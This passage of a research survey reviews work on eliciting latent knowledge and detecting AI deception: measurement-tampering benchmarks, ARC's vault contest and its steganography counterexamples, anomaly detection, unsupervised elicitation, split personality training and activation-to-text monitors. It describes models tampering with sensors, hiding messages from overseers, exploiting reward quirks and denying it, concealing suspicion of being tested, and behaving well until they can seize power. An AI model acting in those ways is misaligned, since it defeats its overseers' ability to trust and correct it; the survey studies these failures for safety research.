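4. It recalculates the scores as the heads change, while continuing to train both heads on the labelled data.

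The algorithm does not push the heads to differ on images outside these two groups. In practice, it works on small batches and raises the bound gradually from zero.

Daniels and colleagues proved that, with two heads, the correct pair of concepts gets the lowest possible score on ACE's disagreement term whenever each kind of conflict is at least as common as the bound assumes. With DivDis, the correct pair gets the lowest possible score only at one mix rate (50% if both concepts are evenly balanced), and with D-BAT only at a mix rate of 100%. Training may still not find the correct pair, since other pairs may score equally well.

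They tested the methods on six image and text datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best when the true rate was 10%. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 50% and above but did badly when conflicts were rarer than the bound. On the original bird photos, where a few labelled birds have the wrong background, ACE with a bound of 0.5 was 92.8% accurate on birds and 90.7% on backgrounds. DivDis scored 91.0% and 72.9%, so ACE's main advantage was in learning the second concept.

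A user who does not know the mix rate can raise the bound until the loss on held-out data jumps. This jump was a strong signal on artificial images and a weaker one on real photos. Daniels and colleagues used the true answers to decide how big a jump should count.

### A diamond in a Python list

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a much closer analogue of ARC's vault. Measurement tampering means making sensors report a good outcome without bringing it about. In their diamond dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code on it. Three measurements then check the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

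In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so the hardness check still passes. The protector's code has already rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. This is a fake positive, because all three measurements look good even though the diamond is gone. In a real positive, the measurements look good and the diamond is there.

The trusted part of the dataset uses only simple actions that never produce fake positives. The untrusted part also includes harder actions, and about 10% of its training examples are unlabeled fake positives. Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones, so it plays the role of ARC's predictor. Most of their detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state as a reporter would. A detector's score is the probability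 that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Their most successful technique uses cases where the measurements disagree. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something has probably tampered with them. The technique trains a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also detect tampering that falsified every measurement. It scored 0.95 on the diamond dataset and 0.86 on a second dataset, in which GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target and predicted what an auditor would find.

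Simply training a probe on trusted stories gave worse results than guessing, because the probe tended to rank the fake positives above the real ones. This is the failure ARC feared from a reporter trained on easy scenes, although results from a small probe on invented stories are weak evidence about larger systems.

The other two datasets were harder. In one, the measurements are software tests, and a fake positive is a faulty program that passes them all, such as an "add" function that doubles its first input when the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique beat the simplest baselines on this dataset. In the other, the task is to judge whether a text meets a condition, using traces that the condition would leave in a rewritten version. The best probes improved on the baselines there but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. A failed attempt at tampering doesn't leave strong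 evidence in either dataset.

Roger and colleagues chose to study tampering detection partly because they thought it was easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge. But they expected that reliable detection would solve "average-case narrow ELK in nearly all cases", provided people can measure the outcome well when there is no tampering. Their datasets were fixed, so no AI was learning to evade the detectors.

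Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on the diamonds and the stories, using the trusted examples as labelled data and ignoring the measurements on the untrusted ones. The measurements almost always look good when the diamond is safe, so the only disagreement that matters is when they look good but the diamond is gone. They therefore trained ACE's heads to disagree only in that direction. This also determined in advance which head should track the diamond, so nobody had to label a tampered example to choose between the heads.

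The probe for botched tampering still did best, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues did not know why it scored higher than in the original tests, and warned against comparing the two sets of results. ACE came within 1% of the probe on the diamonds. It did less well on the stories, but clearly beat both DivDis and the simple baselines. Unlike the probe, ACE does not need examples of failed tampering, which would be an advantage if an AI tampered only when it was sure to succeed. But ACE's bound of 0.1 matched the share of fake positives in the data, which was about 10%, and a vault owner would not know that figure.

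### What ARC's worst case leaves out

These methods need unlabelled examples on which the candidates disagree. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the candidates conflicted in the unlabelled data for DivDis and D-BAT. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the conflict rate differed from the one at which each method works best, and it approaches chance as the conflicts disappear. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that needs no separate unlabelled set, but it still needs some inputs on which the candidates disagree.

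The vault's owner can easily generate unlabelled scenes by running the predictor on new action sequences. Aligned AI had a similar idea for HappyFaces, where it eventually wanted an algorithm to detect an ambiguity from a single image, even a hypothetical one. This might be enough in an average case, but in ARC's worst case, the attack that depends on an unknown fact about transistors may be missing from every sample the owner draws, and the owner can't safely assume any lower bound on the mix rate.

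Even with plenty of conflicting examples, the network must be able to learn the right candidate readily. Benoit and colleagues proved that a large set of candidates can fit the training data, disagree with one another on at least half of the new examples, and still include none that does better than chance. In practice the methods work because networks learn some features more readily than others, and those features must include the right one. With the same labels and one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple network and 56.7% with ResNet18, a more elaborate image network. With another unlabelled set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. Adding candidates did not help. On the bird photos, one version of D-BAT scored 57.1% with both two and five candidates.

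ACE similarly assumes that human concepts correspond to natural gaps in the network's representation of the data. This assumption is plausible for birds, coins and objects in a Python list, but not for the predictors that worry ARC most, whose representations match human concepts badly. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree about unrelated features and still do well on the labelled data. A second head could therefore disagree with the human simulator as often as ACE requires while giving answers unrelated to the diamond.

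## 2022–2026: what happened to research on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training strategies that handled every counterexample it had listed at that point. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC then published a new counterexample to each winning strategy.

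The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. A human simulator gives the same answers whether or not a thief has faked the footage, so its answers should help less than a truthful answer such as "someone has swapped the diamond for a fake".

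ARC's first counterexample was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one. A reporter could answer exactly as a human simulator would, but choose between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond's safe" to pass the second AI one bit of information. Ten such choices can distinguish 1,024 internal states. Entrants responded by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its message in the facts it reports. Footage of the vault reveals nothing about the dark side of the moon, so the reporter can invent events there and use them as a code. Banning questions about the moon would not be enough, because whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone has tampered.

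Another winning strategy resembles Armstrong's plan to study the step from one imperfect model to the next. It trains a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, and rewards small changes between successive reporters. The first predictor is simple enough that honest translation is easy. Suppose a human simulator takes 1,000 lines of code and honestly translating each new predictor takes 50 more lines. Updating the honest reporter is then always a smaller change than replacing it with the human simulator.

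But a predictor may begin to represent the world in a second way. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, where a predictor that tracks single cells might start tracking "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. If translating the new representation takes 5,000 lines, it is simpler to add a human simulator for that part. The reporter then stays honest only about what the predictor still represents in the old way. ARC does not use Armstrong's term "splintering", but this is close to it, because the concept survives many small refinements and fails when the model changes in kind.

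### Why does the diamond appear on camera?

In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described the approach that ARC had by then almost entirely moved to. It starts with scenes in which people are confident that nobody has tampered with anything. The predictor forecasts an intact diamond in these scenes, and the forecast is a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels agree between cameras and barely change over time. Something in the predictor's weights must produce this pattern, and ARC wants an automatic way to find out what. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor forecasts an intact diamond in a new scene, the owner checks whether the explanation still applies.

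Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same only because the thief made a good copy. Even a replica perfect down to the last atom would count as an anomaly. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was.

ARC's approach needs no translation between concepts, because the owner never has to work out which of the predictor's variables mean "diamond". Armstrong would extend "the diamond is in the vault" to the new scene, in several ways if necessary, whereas ARC would only notice that the usual cause is missing and reject the plan.

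Even so, ARC's procedure for handling uncertainty is much like a conservative combination. A little undetected tampering may have slipped into the trusted scenes, so the owner chooses a number ε that is larger than its probable share. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the forecasts could be the full set of good causes. The owner trusts a new forecast only if every such set explains it. Here is how this would work for four separate causes and an ε of 1%:

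| Cause | Share of trusted forecasts | Could the good set omit it? | Plan that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | No | Accept |
| B | 30% | No | Accept |
| C | 9.5% | No | Accept |
| D | 0.5% | Yes | Reject |

Cause D might be tampering or something harmless but rare. In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view, so an ε of one in a billion makes all of them suspect. ARC considered such false alarms manageable.

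ARC was more worried about good plans that work in a new way. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted scenes, a defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as faked footage, and the owner would reject both. ARC's tentative remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is there. When a robber fakes both readings, their common cause is the robber's plan. The owner could therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings normally meet and check that it still connects them. This brings back part of Armstrong's task, because it identifies "the diamond is safe" by what that fact causes and follows it into situations that the trusted scenes did not include.

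ARC had no precise definition of an explanation, and was spending about a third of its research on finding one. Others tried simpler anomaly detectors on real models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

### Objections from a former colleague

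David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and in spring 2025 he published three posts on the obstacles to its plans. He expected anomaly detection to raise constant false alarms. If a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots and the vault's AI shoots them down with its own swarm, the diamond stays in place for a reason that appears nowhere in the trusted scenes. His colleagues thought only such outlandish events would cause problems, but Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He admitted that this was hard to argue about because nobody had designed the algorithm.

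By then, ARC hoped to distinguish tampering from good defences by exploiting how fragile tampering is. If you delete half the steps of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond but the cameras will still agree, whereas half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this was clever but found cases where it fails. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might achieve nothing, so the cameras would still agree. Or the robber might fake the footage while an honest AI protects every camera. Half of the honest plan then protects only half the cameras, so they disagree and the owner rejects the honest AI. ARC had no solution to the second case.

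His biggest fear concerned which facts about a model need explaining. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data, and nothing inside the network explains it further. A method has to leave some facts like this one unexplained. But if it also leaves unexplained why the model behaves well when asked, it will miss a model that behaves well only until it can seize power. Such a model might even pass a test that looks for unusual reasons behind its behavior, because it has been doing whatever helps it gain power all along.

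The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended the posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. One of its researchers replied to Matolcsi that the best case for the work was a more limited goal, a formal theory of explanation that applies convincingly to neural networks. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts. Matolcsi had the impression that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, but his own estimate was much lower.

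The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved further from the original vault problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on using a network's weights to estimate its behavior, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

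The same account gives an example. Suppose you want to know whether numbers below about a billion more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. You check 1,000 of them and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. Ordinary sampling would project this lead of four percentage points onto the rest. ARC's kind of estimator treats the unchecked numbers as evenly split, so it estimates a lead of only 40 out of about a billion. This caution is useful with a model that may have learned to behave well on exactly the inputs people test. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does.

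Such an estimate still needs a definition of bad behaviour. The researcher calls defining it the most neglected part of the programme, and says this work includes distinguishing "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good". Armstrong's example of happy humans and videos of happy humans illustrates the same distinction. ARC set this half of the problem aside in 2021 and, according to the researcher, has spent very little time on it recently.

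### Truth and its rivals

Other researchers looked for latent knowledge in existing language models. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which tries to find a model's representation of truth without any labels. It takes a question such as "Is 7 + 5 = 12?", appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's activations for each. A probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

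(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method did better than asking the model directly across ten varied datasets.

However, properties other than truth also reverse when you change "Yes" to "No". If the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes, "agrees with Alice" also holds for one version and fails for the other. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the search can find a property like this instead of truth. The search's loss cannot distinguish the two, just as ARC's training data cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

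Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods. Some used no labels, including contrast-consistent search and a prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples. Another trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and hoped that it would carry over to harder questions. The team, which included Fabien Roger of the measurement-tampering benchmarks, built datasets in which some other property competes with the one the prompt asks about:

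| Data | What the prompt asks about | Competing property |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of solutions to school maths problems | Which solution is correct | A character's approval, extra punctuation or a change of tense |
| Political statements | Factual accuracy or political leaning | The other of the two |
| Comments on news sites | One feature, such as toxicity | Another, such as sexual explicitness |

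Most methods found whichever property was most prominent in the model's activations, regardless of which property the prompt specified. They did well when the prompt specified political leaning or toxicity, which were the most prominent properties, and badly when it specified the alternatives.

One possible remedy was to train several probes and combine their scores, in the hope that at least one had found the right property. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that an ensemble built from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided picking out political leaning in the political statements, but the same kind of ensemble failed on the news comments. Combining the unsupervised loss with the easy labelled examples also helped only sometimes.

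Unbalanced data caused further trouble. In one dataset, each example was a sequence of computer commands, either safe or malicious, and 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with an equal split, partly because they picked up features such as the length of the answer. They often got worse as malicious examples became rarer. The vault's owner would face this problem too, because almost none of the available scenes involve any faking.

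Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths. The prompting method marked every liberal opinion as correct.

Canavan and colleagues describe the main failure as one of salience and trace their ensembles to earlier work on overfitting rather than to Armstrong. Their maths test is not quite a case of splintering, because the character's approval was never related to correctness, so no concept broke down in the move to a new setting. The probe trained on number comparisons is a better match, because it has to extend "true" from an easy setting to a harder one. Like Armstrong's first stage, the ensembles rely on the right concept being somewhere on the list. None of the models was concealing knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about deceptive systems. But they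 do show that elicitation can fail without deception, and an owner with no correct answers to check against might not notice. A month after the post, AXRP host Daniel Filan set his own challenge in *My unsupervised elicitation challenge*.

### Asking the model to review itself

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to elicit the model's latent knowledge in words. They added a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, that stays off while the model writes its answer. The adapter then switches on, and the model reviews the answer, ending with a verdict of pass or fail.

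To produce training data, another AI gave models tasks with hidden instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, then judged their answers. The judge knew about the instructions, much as the trusted operator in ARC's game knows what really happened in the vault. Dietz and colleagues tried to keep only examples in which the model misbehaved and was aware of it, because a reviewer trained on mistakes the model never made would learn to report things it doesn't know.

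They tested the reviewer on a version of Llama, an open language model, that had learned to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and to deny doing so. One quirk favoured answers that mention the populations of countries. An outsider who saw the model mention a population would have no way of knowing that it was exploiting a quirk.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
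|---|---|---|
| The quirky model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter trained on the quirky model's answers to other topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |

Some written reviews named the quirk. A reviewer that only imitated an outside judge could not have done this, so this is evidence that the reviewer had access to something the model had learned. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer reports why the model wrote a particular answer. In the main version, the adapter is active while the model rereads its answer, which changes the internal state. A variant that preserves the original state was less accurate overall (84.8% or 87.3%, compared with 96.0%). The reviewer might therefore have learned the quirks and be recognising them in the text, as it could in anyone else's text. Dietz and colleagues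 trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts.

The result in the last row of the table comes closest to concept extrapolation. That adapter's training data left out every topic related to exploiting rewards, so the adapter had to extend "misbehaviour" to a kind absent from that data. Dietz and colleagues cite ARC's ELK report as a motivation, but call the result cross-topic generalization. In March 2026, Oscar Gilg, one of the team, followed up with *Ablating Split Personality Training*, which removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used split personality training as a baseline for a newer technique.

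### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a method very similar to the most common entry in ARC's contest. One copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

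Nothing in this training explicitly rewards text that is readable or true, so ARC's steganography objection applies to it. In practice, the explanations became more informative during training on three Claude models. Both copies start as ordinary language models, which probably makes plain descriptions easier to find than a private code, but this can't be assumed in ARC's worst case. A successful reconstruction also shows only that the second copy understood the text. If a predictor had a concept for the unknown transistor attack, the first copy might describe it in words that only another AI could decode.

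Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translations revealed things Claude did not say. In a safety test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the time the translations contained signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. They contained such signs in less than 1% of real conversations. In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them.

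The translations sometimes contain made-up details. A reader can check claims about a conversation against the transcript, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, which is the original difficulty of ELK. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the translations and tries to confirm them by other methods. Translating every activation in a long transcript would also take too much computation, because each translation runs to hundreds of words or word fragments.

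Simple probes take less compute and cover less. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal that appears when a model cheats to get a reward. These probes can run in real time.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants such tools soon. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less and less. Fully explaining how networks work has proved difficult, and Lindsey's team has shifted from that long-term aim to research that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. Lindsey presents this as practical safety work rather than a solution to ELK or concept extrapolation, and does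 not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
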